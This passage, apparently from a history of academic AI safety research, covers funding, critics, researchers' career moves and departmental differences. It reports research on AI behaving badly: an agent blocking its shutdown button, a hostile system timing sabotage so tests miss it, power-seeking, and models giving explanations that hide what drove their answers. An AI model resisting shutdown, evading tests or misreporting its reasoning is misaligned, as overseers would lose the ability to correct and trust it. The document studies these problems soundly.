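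Organisations outside universities were receiving larger sums. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced over $30 million in commitments from 2025 alone to FAR.AI, a research charity founded by Adam Gleave, a former doctoral student at the Berkeley centre. The centre's three direct grants from Open Philanthropy total $17.7 million over about ten years. FAR.AI's principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so its donors partly overlapped with the centre's.

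### What the fall of FTX cost

For most of 2022, the field seemed about to gain a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a supporter of effective altruism, set up the Future Fund that February. Its goal was to give away at least $100 million within the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who ran the foundation behind it, had done research at Bostrom's institute and had then investigated the Berkeley renewal for Open Philanthropy.

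On 10 November 2022 the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Researchers who had hired people or turned down other offers because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover gifts for its creditors. Stanford University said in 2023 that it would return all the money it had received from FTX and related companies, most of which was for pandemic research. A small group that has already spent its grant on salaries may not be able to afford this.

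The centres in Oxford and Berkeley probably lost little money directly when FTX collapsed. FTX does not appear among the Berkeley centre's donors in the EA Forum's list, and the Oxford institute could not hire anyway. The indirect harm was greater. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it considered how many of the projects that had lost FTX funding to support, so the field, which had hoped to rely less on Open Philanthropy, now relied on it more. Bankman-Fried had also given effective altruism as his reason for making money, so journalists covering his trial could connect the movement with fraud even if no university researcher had done anything wrong.

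### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, a large holding of a cryptocurrency without conditions. Politico reported in 2024 that the holding was worth more than $660 million. The institute put part of it into an endowment, so it no longer had to ask Buterin or anyone else for its running costs. In its annual report for 2024, the institute gave its income as about $85,000 and its spending as $17.4 million, nearly half of it on grants, and the endowment covered the difference.

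One gift can therefore make an organisation independent of donors, including the one who made it. But the board then chooses the projects, and in 2024 it had five members, including Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn. That year the institute gave $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president was Russell. Russell also sat on the panel that graded AI companies for the institute's first safety index. He was well qualified for both roles, but they add to the impression that a few people were funding and assessing one another.

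The institute's fellowships brought the money into ordinary university departments. The doctoral fellowships pay tuition, a stipend and research costs, and a similar scheme funds postdoctoral researchers. The first class, in 2022, included students at Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT. The third, in 2024, had only two doctoral and two postdoctoral fellows. The donor chooses who gets the money, but a university must still admit the student and award the degree, and a supervisor must agree to take her on. Supervisors can more easily accept a student with five years of outside funding than one who needs a share of a grant.

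### Public money, often with private partners

Government support came later and in smaller amounts. Russell's centre held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after it opened. The National Science Foundation paid for 51 people, including specialists in programming languages, control theory, health care and law, to meet in Berkeley and plan research on provably safe and beneficial AI.

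The NSF then opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with about $20 million to award. In October 2023 it announced the first $10.9 million in awards, including one for a University of Wisconsin–Madison project on learning safely from unsorted real-world data. Applicants went through the agency's usual peer review. But Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme and supplied part of the money, so the agency's involvement is not a fully independent endorsement of the subject.

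Britain's AI Security Institute spent more through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million and partners including Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, a charity funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 awards and put the total at £27 million. That is at most £450,000 per project on average, enough for two or three researchers for a couple of years. In February 2026 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute with government and private supporters, committed a million dollars to a global AI safety initiative (CIFAR, 2026).

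Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies whose products the researchers may criticise. This is a different and possibly worse problem than dependence on effective altruists, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in which risks people worry about and Moskovitz's foundation mostly does not. Having a public body select the projects gives some protection, because it can fund an unwelcome study without asking the company first, provided it doesn't need the company's money for the next round.

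By 2026 universities without a famous centre treated these donors as ordinary sources of research income. That March, Ohio State's foundation office briefed faculty on grants from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving and went through the current calls for proposals, according to TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026).

### The critics' case

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues criticise how the field formed its consensus. They studied the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, safety research and prize competitions, and describe recruitment and research that reinforce each other. Members then take the community's assumptions with them into companies, universities and policy organisations.

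The careers charity 80,000 Hours recommends the Berkeley centre's reading list to students, and Open Philanthropy has funded both the charity and the centre. Without anyone being dishonest, a student could read the list on the charity's advice, win a fellowship from an allied donor and publish a forecast that the donor then cites in support of more fellowships.

The Future Fund's prizes were an extreme case of donor influence. Two months before FTX collapsed, the fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. Inviting disagreement was admirable, and few donors do it, but the fund's own judgement of what was persuasive still greatly influenced what people wrote.

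The criticism undermines the habit of treating agreement within the field as evidence, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think the danger is extreme, and a donor who agrees with them gives grants to 50 of the 100. A survey of grant-holders would find that all of them think the danger is extreme, although 900 of the 1,000 researchers do not. Sandberg made a similar complaint about the uniform outlook of Bostrom's institute.

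Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email, go much further. Their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL bundle* is named after the initials of seven connected movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence to these movements, and the movements' ideas to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that talk of safety helps companies gather more power and avoid responsibility for the harm they already do to marginalised people.

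Where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true, and a researcher who has never read Bostrom can study why a robot might resist its off switch. Some people in this history also oppose the race to build such systems, so it is unfair to treat them and the companies as a single movement. The history matters more for which problems get money. A donor who thinks mostly about the distant future will probably give less to research on biased hiring software, however good that research is.

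Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system with a defined task, such as a bridge or a spam filter, but not one meant to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions in which it has to work. Russell has come close to the same view. As a judge for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, he said that no company's current activity "provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build narrower systems, while Russell has wanted to put AI on a new foundation.

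Press reports have concentrated on students. In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post described how wealthy donors paid for AI safety clubs, courses and fellowships on American campuses. Companies and governments have long recruited students too, but a student who is likely to recognise a bank at a careers fair as a recruiter may not realise that a discussion group has a donor.

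Critics of AI safety now have academic funding too. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, gave 66,000 kroner (about €8,800) for a workshop at the University of Copenhagen. The workshop's summary, in the foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026), describes AI safety as "tightly entangled with Silicon Valley capital" and asks whose vision of the future it protects.

### What the centres can answer

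The centres point first to peer review as evidence of their academic legitimacy. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted 54 papers from the centre in the 18 months to the end of 2021. He wrote that the group aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences because it wanted its approach to become normal in AI and not stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community".

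One result shows why this is a reasonable defence. Researchers at the centre and elsewhere found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. The trick would not fool a competent human player, so it exposed a gap in what the programs had learned. The researchers presented the work at a leading machine-learning conference in 2023, and anyone with the software can check it. Readers who think existential risk is nonsense have as much reason as anyone to believe the result. Peer review is a weaker answer to Ahmed and her colleagues, though, because reviewers can't judge papers that were never written for lack of a grant.

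The centres can also point to senior researchers who did not need these donors. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, redirected his research at about the same time. That month both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The charity that organised it, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, had taken money from both Open Philanthropy and FTX, but it is hard to believe that a grant explains Hinton's opinion. Hinton and Bengio may still be wrong, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and did not need the donors either, rejects their warnings.

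Together these replies are a good answer to the charge that donors invented the subject, but a weaker one to the charge that donors decided how much work was done on it and which parts grew fastest.

### A field that outlived its donor

Donors have built academic fields before. Steven Teles, in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), describes how the John M. Olin Foundation funded law and economics programmes at leading American law schools. The foundation hoped students who learned to judge laws by their costs and benefits would become more sympathetic to free markets. It also saw that elite schools would accept economics more readily than an openly conservative programme.

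Olin's money helped law and economics grow, and scholars argued about its political slant for decades. But many scholars who used the method disagreed with the foundation's politics, and the schools gave permanent posts to people who taught it. The field continued after the foundation closed in 2005, as its founder had wished it to close.

AI safety has not yet lost its largest donor. In Berkeley, the professors' posts are permanent, but most of the researchers around them depend on grants. The comparison with the Olin Foundation also leaves out the AI companies, which have far more money than Olin had and now fund alignment research themselves.

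## Researchers who left for AI companies, other universities and new organisations

AI companies also hired many of the people who had learned alignment research at the university centres. Others became professors elsewhere or set up non-profits. The table shows where eleven of them went. Two ended up at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Most of the Berkeley entries come from the staff and alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is undated and partly out of date. Jan Leike's post is the one Ough reported in November 2024.

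| Name | Centre | Role there | Next post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Oxford | Safety researcher | DeepMind, then OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Owain Evans | Oxford | Alignment researcher | Head of a new research group in Berkeley | The same |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Professor | Google DeepMind | Director of AI safety and alignment there, and still a Berkeley professor |
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley | Doctoral student | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
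| Alex Turner | Berkeley | Research fellow | Google DeepMind | Resigned in 2026 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley | Doctoral student | Professor at MIT | The same |
| Jaime Fisac | Berkeley | Doctoral student | Waymo, a self-driving car company | Professor at Princeton |
| Adam Gleave | Berkeley | Doctoral student | Founder of FAR.AI | The same |
| Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley | Doctoral student | Director of the Center for AI Safety | The same |
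| Lawrence Chan | Berkeley | Doctoral student | Redwood Research, a safety non-profit | METR |
| Josh Engels | MIT | Doctoral student | Google DeepMind | METR |

Allan Dafoe, who set up Oxford's governance programme, joined DeepMind in 2021. Zoubin Ghahramani, the Leverhulme centre's first deputy director, went to Uber and later to Google. Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks, who studied the internal workings of language models with Tegmark, joined Anthropic. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at Cambridge, moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

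### Counting Berkeley's alumni

The Berkeley list has 22 alumni, not counting interns. Seven work at Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, five are professors at American universities, and five work for non-profits. The other five include two doctoral students at other universities, the head of a small company and a researcher at Cruise, which made self-driving cars.

Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students at Berkeley. Three of these, Hadfield-Menell, Fisac and Dorsa Sadigh, who is at Stanford, finished their doctorates by 2020 and became professors. None of the six who finished in 2022 or later has become a professor. Four went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and two run non-profits.

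Six people are too few to establish a trend, and some of them may still become professors, as Fisac did at Princeton after working for Waymo. But the shift towards companies fits the period, because by 2022 companies had language models that no university could afford to build.

The count has other weaknesses. Turner has left Google DeepMind, so the figure of seven was wrong by late 2026. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Beth Barnes, who was one of the centre's first interns in 2017 and later founded METR, is still listed as a researcher at OpenAI. Scott Emmons, a former student of Russell's who went to Google DeepMind, is listed under "affiliates", so he is not among the 22.

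Readers can also infer little about a researcher's work from the employer's name. Shah, Turner and Sam Toyer all joined teams that work on safety or alignment. Smitha Milli, who once proposed the trial period of obedience that Carey criticised, went to Meta, where she studies how systems such as social media rankings affect their users.

### Professors and their students

CHAI (2021) announced two of the professorships, Hadfield-Menell's at MIT and Karthika Mohan's at Oregon State. By 2024 Stephen Casper, who had worked at the Berkeley centre, was doing a doctorate with Hadfield-Menell, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors*. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell had advised at MIT, began a doctorate in Berkeley in 2024.

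Sadigh supervised Erdem Biyik at Stanford. He then worked at Berkeley under Russell and Dragan before joining the University of Southern California as a professor in 2023. At least three of the Berkeley centre's doctoral students first came there as interns.

This passes on experience that papers leave out, but it also means many students meet the same few teachers, which is close to what Ahmed and her colleagues complained about. The professors' subjects are more varied, though. Sadigh, Biyik and Fisac mostly study how robots can learn from people and work safely around them, and Mohan studies how to infer causes from data, so a student could join any of these groups without an opinion on superintelligence.

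### New organisations

A new graduate normally needs a faculty post to lead a research group, and even then needs the department's agreement to hire. Gleave could employ people as soon as donors supported FAR.AI, and its staff include Vael Gates, another of the 22. Evans also built his group outside a university, after years at an institute that could no longer hire.

Non-profits have taken over some of the training too. Daniel Filan, a former student of Russell's, is a research manager at MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Evans mentors people through MATS and another fellowship, Astra. Both offer funding and office space in Berkeley.

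These programmes can't award degrees, and a few months with a mentor is no substitute for several years with a supervisor. They also draw on the donors who supported the university centres, so a researcher who leaves a department for a non-profit still depends on the same donors.

### What the companies offered

The most obvious attraction was access to the models. The Oxford researchers behind TruthfulQA could test the largest GPT-3 model only because OpenAI let them. At MIT, Engels worked on mechanistic interpretability, much of which researchers can do on models anyone can download. According to the MATS page *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, he worked at Google DeepMind on post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and on stress-testing the company's alignment methods. Outsiders can test a finished model but can't train it in two different ways and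 compare the results.

Companies also have far more computing power, although their safety teams don't always get it. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

In some cases a company offered more academic freedom than a university. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, finished his doctorate in 2018 and joined Google Brain, a Google AI laboratory. He did not come from any of the five centres. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) called Google Brain a dream job and by far the best place to do research in the open. He left after seven years because a lot had changed, including Brain's merger into DeepMind. He then joined Anthropic, another AI company, for a year rather than moving to a university.

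Pay presumably matters too, but there is little public evidence of what these researchers earn. Ough says the Oxford institute's administrators could have been earning "vast corporate salaries", so the pay gap was not limited to researchers. The best-known sums involve a few famous people. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of the team at his company, Character.ai. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, and two days later the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving for Anthropic. These sums show how hard the companies compete for people, but not what a new graduate earns.

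Universities also pushed researchers out. Those whose contracts at the Oxford institute ended during the hiring freeze had to find work elsewhere, and a company could hire them within weeks.

### Resignations in 2026

Some of these researchers left the companies in 2026. Turner, the critic of TruthfulQA, had worked in Berkeley in 2022 and 2023 before joining Google DeepMind. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how he began in January by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people. His campaign grew into an attempt to stop a contract with the Pentagon.

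The contract went ahead. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner objected that the contract had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he could not stay in good conscience. DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had pledged in 2018 not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis says the company's principles have not changed, but Turner points out that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the ban on weapons from Google's AI principles.

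Turner warns that readers can't check his account of private conversations, but the dispute is not in doubt. Current and former employees also told Fortune (2026) about tension inside the laboratory, which had been fighting publicly with its staff over defence contracts.

Engels left the same company that August for a different reason. Raj reports in *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* that Engels had enjoyed the work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels thought that AI systems were becoming less aligned and that companies were not ready to let them build their own successors. At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether the industry was on course to solve it. Turner, by contrast, thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

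Other people with no known link to the five centres resigned at about the same time. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, warned that AI could kill everyone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about existential risk, but thought that the companies were careless and that no set of rules would work without a better safety culture.

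Most of the publicly known moves were to non-profits. Rosie Campbell, once the Berkeley centre's assistant director, worked at OpenAI and is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. None of the people in this chapter is known to have left a frontier AI company for a faculty post in 2025 or 2026. Earlier examples of such moves include Pieter Abbeel, one of Hadfield-Menell's supervisors, who was at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 while a Berkeley professor, and Jakob Foerster, an affiliate of the Berkeley centre, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory before he became a professor at Oxford. A faculty search usually takes most of a year and depends on a vacancy, so someone who resigns suddenly may find a non-profit much easier to join.

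### Did safety research gain or lose?

Defenders of the moves argue that safety methods matter only if the companies that train the strongest models use them. RLHF, which Leike helped create after he left Oxford, supports this argument, as Ough writes that it now underlies every major language model. Assistance games, by contrast, stayed mainly in universities.

But RLHF also made chatbots more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. Its success is evidence that companies will take up safety work that improves the product. It is much weaker evidence of how they act when safety would delay a product or lose them a contract.

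The 2026 resignations bear more directly on that question. Turner spent months trying to hold Google to its pledge and failed, though he says Anthropic defended the limits it had set. That September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not resign.

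Having worked at an AI company can also make a critic more effective. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and that company heads added to it by calling for a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, wants the public to worry about these risks, and the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed people that summer. Even so, a professor who said the same thing would probably have reached fewer people.

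The main argument against the moves is that they leave universities with fewer supervisors. If each of Berkeley's five alumni professors trains one doctoral student a year, they will train 50 in a decade, more than twice the number of alumni on the list. A researcher at a company may mentor colleagues and interns but can't award a doctorate.

How much universities lose when safety researchers leave depends on whether vacancies or good candidates are scarcer. Suppose a department has one vacancy and two good candidates who work on safety. If a company hires one, the department can appoint the other and loses little. If companies hire both, the post may go to someone in another field who keeps it for thirty years. On this reasoning, the departures did limited harm while few departments wanted a safety researcher, but would do more as demand grows. The six most recent Berkeley doctorates are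 a reason for concern, but they don't show how many of those graduates applied for a professorship or would have got one.

Dragan's arrangement avoids part of the loss, because she has kept her chair while directing safety work at Google DeepMind. Her students can still have a supervisor who knows how a company trains its models. But a government that wants independent advice on Google's safety claims can't treat her as an outside expert, however honest she is. It would do better to ask Hadfield-Menell, Fisac or Engels, who is now at METR, although METR can test a company's unreleased models only if the company lets it.

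## Why alignment took root in some departments and not others

Hadfield-Menell and Fisac can train doctoral students because ordinary departments hired them as professors. Technical alignment research has lasted for years in some departments and hardly started in others, sometimes on the same campus. This may be because the departments differed in whether they could admit doctoral students in computer science, where their researchers published and how well the host discipline regarded the founder. Differences in funding terms, access to computing power and starting year may also have mattered. For this comparison, the work has taken root if it outlasted the contracts and grants that first paid for it.

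### Two homes in one university

When Oxford closed Bostrom's institute, it told Ough that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue its work. Researchers in computer science were already doing so. In June 2024, two months after the closure, Yarin Gal, a professor in that department, and Sebastian Farquhar published with two colleagues a way to detect some of the false statements that language models make up. Farquhar had earlier run a policy project linked to the institute.

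Their method asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If ten answers all mean "1989", the model's uncertainty is zero. If five mean 1989, three mean 1991 and two mean 1987, the uncertainty is

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 1.5 bits,

which is more than the one bit in a coin toss, so the user should distrust the answer. The method misses a model that makes the same mistake every time. Those are the errors TruthfulQA had looked for in 2021, when Lin and Evans were working across town under the philosophy faculty.

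Both groups did good work on closely related problems, but Gal had a permanent post in a department that admits students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy tried to give Bostrom's institute students too, recommending $939,263 for doctoral places there on top of its large 2018 grant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. If fees and living costs come to $50,000 a year and a doctorate takes four years, that pays for fewer than five students, all with supervisors in other departments. Lewis Hammond, who worked at the institute while taking a doctorate in computer science, lost his workplace when it closed but kept his place on the degree.

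The contrast between departments is less clear at Cambridge. David Krueger joined the engineering department in 2021 and built a group that worked on alignment. In its best-known experiment, published in 2022, the researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it had learned the wrong goal, and its training scores could not have revealed this.

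Cambridge's interdisciplinary Institute for Technology and Humanity could also admit students, and it lists Lucius Caviola as an assistant professor and the Leverhulme centre's director of admissions. But its degrees are mostly in the ethics and social effects of AI, so it did not attract many students who wanted to train neural networks. The Cambridge laboratory lost its leader after about three years, when Krueger left for Montréal in 2024.

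At MIT, alignment research took root in two departments. Hadfield-Menell started a group in electrical engineering and computer science in 2021, when Tegmark was already supervising alignment research in physics. In 2023 Hadfield-Menell, his student Casper and some thirty co-authors sorted the known faults of RLHF into those that better engineering might fix and those inherent in the method. One fault they considered inherent is that a single reward function can't represent people who disagree. If 60 users in 100 want blunt answers about their health and 40 want gentle ones, a model trained on the pooled ratings learns to be blunt with everybody.

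Tegmark's group shows that alignment research can take root outside computer science. He had a permanent post in physics for his work on cosmology, so he was free to change subjects. He could also take on students from other departments, such as Kantamneni. When he retires, though, the physics department will probably replace him with a physicist who works on something else, whereas a computer science department that lost an alignment researcher might consider hiring another.

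### Groups without a popular book

Some alignment groups formed around professors who were little known to the public. Samuel Bowman was known for tests of how well programs understand language before he started an alignment group at New York University in the early 2020s. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin, Bowman and two colleagues showed language models worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)", then asked a new question. The models often chose (A) too, and their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern.

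Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto were known for research on training neural networks and describing them mathematically. Both turned to alignment at about the same time as Bowman. All three already had academic posts, so none had to persuade a university to set up a centre first. All three also spent long periods at Anthropic, and a group with only one professor struggles when that professor goes on leave.

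These cases are biased towards successes, and the bias is hard to remove because a professor who tried and failed to start an alignment group leaves few traces. The cases are also not independent, since Hadfield-Menell learned the subject in Russell's centre.

### A philosophy institute that played by the rules

If Bostrom's institute failed because it did not behave like part of a philosophy faculty, a more conventional institute in the same faculty should have lasted. The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018, was close to a test of this idea. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people who want to do the most good should choose between problems. Open Philanthropy supported it, as it had supported Bostrom.

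The Global Priorities Institute's leaders had secure careers in the disciplines that would judge them. Hilary Greaves, the first director, was an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from her post at Toronto but still went back each autumn to teach, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. This solved a problem Richard Chappell had raised in the online discussion of Sandberg's report, that established academics, especially those with families, would never give up a permanent post for a short contract. The advisory board listed in the institute's *Our team* included two holders of Oxford's best-known chair in moral philosophy, along with Peter Singer and the Nobel-winning economist Michael Kremer.

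The institute also published in the kinds of venues philosophers expected. Its publication list has about 40 philosophy papers and chapters on future generations and the long-term future, and 13 on risks from AI. Six of those 13 appeared in journals, three of them in *Philosophical Studies*. In economics, it took on pre-doctoral research assistants, 14 of whom went on to places such as Chicago, Stanford and MIT.

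In November 2024, Ough contrasted the survival of the Global Priorities Institute with the end of Bostrom's institute. Although it had published in the right journals, the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its own history gives no reason, and no public explanation is known, so the closure is not evidence that the faculty turned against it. The money may have run out, or its leaders may have decided to stop.

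Its staff have continued parts of its work elsewhere. Caviola went to Cambridge and David Thorstad to Vanderbilt University. Andreas Mogensen now leads a successor at the London School of Economics. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two four-year posts, ideally starting in September 2027, for people who can publish in top philosophy journals. Research on transformative AI was "desirable but not essential".

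### What philosophers contribute

Engineers usually ask how to build a system that meets some standard, while philosophers and economists have done more to examine whether the standard is coherent and whether the arguments for expecting trouble are good.

The off switch is the clearest example. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training an agent to have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. It might prefer shelving 20 boxes in two days to shelving 18 in two days, but it would have no preference between either of these and running for one day. Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent pursues its goal while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

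Suppose a warehouse agent will run for one day or two, depending on whether someone presses the button after the first day. It can leave the button alone or spend some time blocking it.

| Plan | Boxes if it runs one day | Boxes if it runs two days | Chance of running two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Block the button | 8 | 18 | 99% |

An ordinary agent multiplies boxes by probabilities. It expects 15 boxes if it leaves the button alone and 17.9 if it blocks it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent ignores the last column. It gets two fewer boxes if it blocks the button, whichever way things turn out, so it has no reason to.

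The agent can still plan. If it weighs the two lengths equally, it will build a trolley that cuts the first day's work to 5 boxes but raises the two-day total to 30, because the average of the one-day and two-day totals rises from 15 to 17.5. It also gives weight to the one-day future, so unlike the interruptible agents of Orseau and Armstrong, it has a reason to put fragile things down in time.

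The proposal works only if resisting shutdown makes the agent worse at its task. If the agent could use parts of the button to shelve 11 boxes in one day and 21 in two, it would take the button apart. Carey found the same problem in an earlier proposal. Thornley and four colleagues have trained simple agents that move around small grids to have roughly these preferences. The agents learned both to pursue their goals and to be neutral about how long they ran. These experiments don't show whether anyone could train a large language model to acquire and keep such preferences.

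Economists at the institute looked at tests. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen asked what an overseer could do if the AI system might be hostile but could not remember earlier tests or tell a test from the real job. Take a simplified case in which sabotage during the real job is worth 100 to the system, doing the job properly is worth 10, and a system caught sabotaging a test gets nothing. With *n* tests before the job, a system that sabotages with probability *q* each time expects

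(1 − *q*)ⁿ × (100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)).

With one test, the system does best to sabotage about 44 per cent of the time. With four tests, that rate falls to 11 per cent, and with nine or more, to zero. If sabotage were worth 1,000, the overseer would need 99 tests to bring the rate to zero. The hard part for engineers is then making tests that a capable system can't recognise.

Other philosophers have attacked arguments that alignment researchers relied on. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems suggesting that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down at once or stay on and then choose one of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for the agent's goal, staying on is the better choice for three goals in four. But this counts possible goals, and companies don't choose goals at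 random. Training might make goals that favour shutting down much more common, or much rarer. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper by Thorstad that the Global Priorities Institute published, argues that theorems of this kind don't establish everything people have concluded from them.

Adam Bales, also at the institute, examined a common reason for expecting advanced AI to behave like the single-minded maximiser in Bostrom's book. On this argument, a clever agent must have consistent preferences to avoid being exploited. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a penny for each swap indefinitely. Bales argued that the conclusion does not follow. This matters to Thornley, whose agents lack some preferences by design.

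Philosophers can also be too quick to reassure. In 2023 Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University argued that agents built on language models make a catastrophe less likely, because they keep their goals and plans in plain English. People can read them, and designers don't have to express what they want as a formula. The Turpin experiment in New York gives reason to doubt this, since a model whose written reasons leave out what influenced it may also write plans that don't match what it will do. Neither department could have settled the question alone, because the philosophers had explained why readable plans would matter and the computer scientists could check whether the writing matched what the model did.

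A growing part of the philosophical work concerns what people might owe to machines. The Global Priorities Institute lists *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Jeff Sebo and David Chalmers of New York University wrote with others. It argues that some AI systems might soon have interests that matter morally. Engineers have no special expertise on that question.

### Testing the explanations

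| Explanation | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|
| The founder was eminent in the host discipline | Hadfield-Menell and Krueger were new appointments; Price and Rees were eminent at Cambridge |
| Researchers shared the host's publishing venues | The Global Priorities Institute published in philosophy journals and closed |
| The money was long-term or flexible | The Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge ten years and a free choice of subject |
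| The group had a lot of computing power | Berkeley's first results were proofs |
| The group started after large language models | Berkeley started in 2016 |
| A professor could supervise technical doctoral students | None as a requirement, but Krueger's group shows that it isn't enough |

Each of the first five explanations still explains part of the pattern. Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre because of his reputation, but Hadfield-Menell did not need a comparable reputation to get a post in a department that already wanted people in AI. Money affected how many people a group could hire, but it can't explain where the work lasted, since the same donor backed Berkeley's centre and both Oxford institutes, and only Berkeley's is still open.

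Bostrom's institute published at AI conferences but depended on philosophers for its contracts. Publishing in a field's venues helps a centre only if that field also does the hiring, and the example of the Global Priorities Institute suggests that even this may not be enough.

Computing power mattered less than one might expect, since Krueger's coin experiment used a simple game and the Oxford team behind TruthfulQA used OpenAI's models. A shortage of it better explains why researchers left universities altogether. Timing accounts for some of the growth after 2020. Researchers in Bowman's field had spent years testing whether programs understood language, and language models gave them a reason to ask whether those programs were honest. But Cambridge's two older centres did not become homes for technical alignment work in the same years.

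The remaining explanation is the presence of a professor with technical students. In these cases, the work lasted only in departments that had one, whether the students came from the professor's own department or, like some of Tegmark's, from another. This is partly because a professor's post is designed to outlast a grant. But a group that depends on one person can stall when that person moves or takes leave, as Cambridge and New York show. Berkeley is less vulnerable because several other professors there work on the subject alongside Russell, and Toronto had two professors.

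Philosophers could in principle meet the same condition, and their research costs little because it needs mostly time and a library. But philosophy faculties mostly hire for established subjects. Thorstad's move to Vanderbilt suggests that one solution is to win an ordinary philosophy post and continue working on questions about AI there. A donor could give more people that chance by endowing a permanent chair, which none of the founding grants to these five groups is known to have done.
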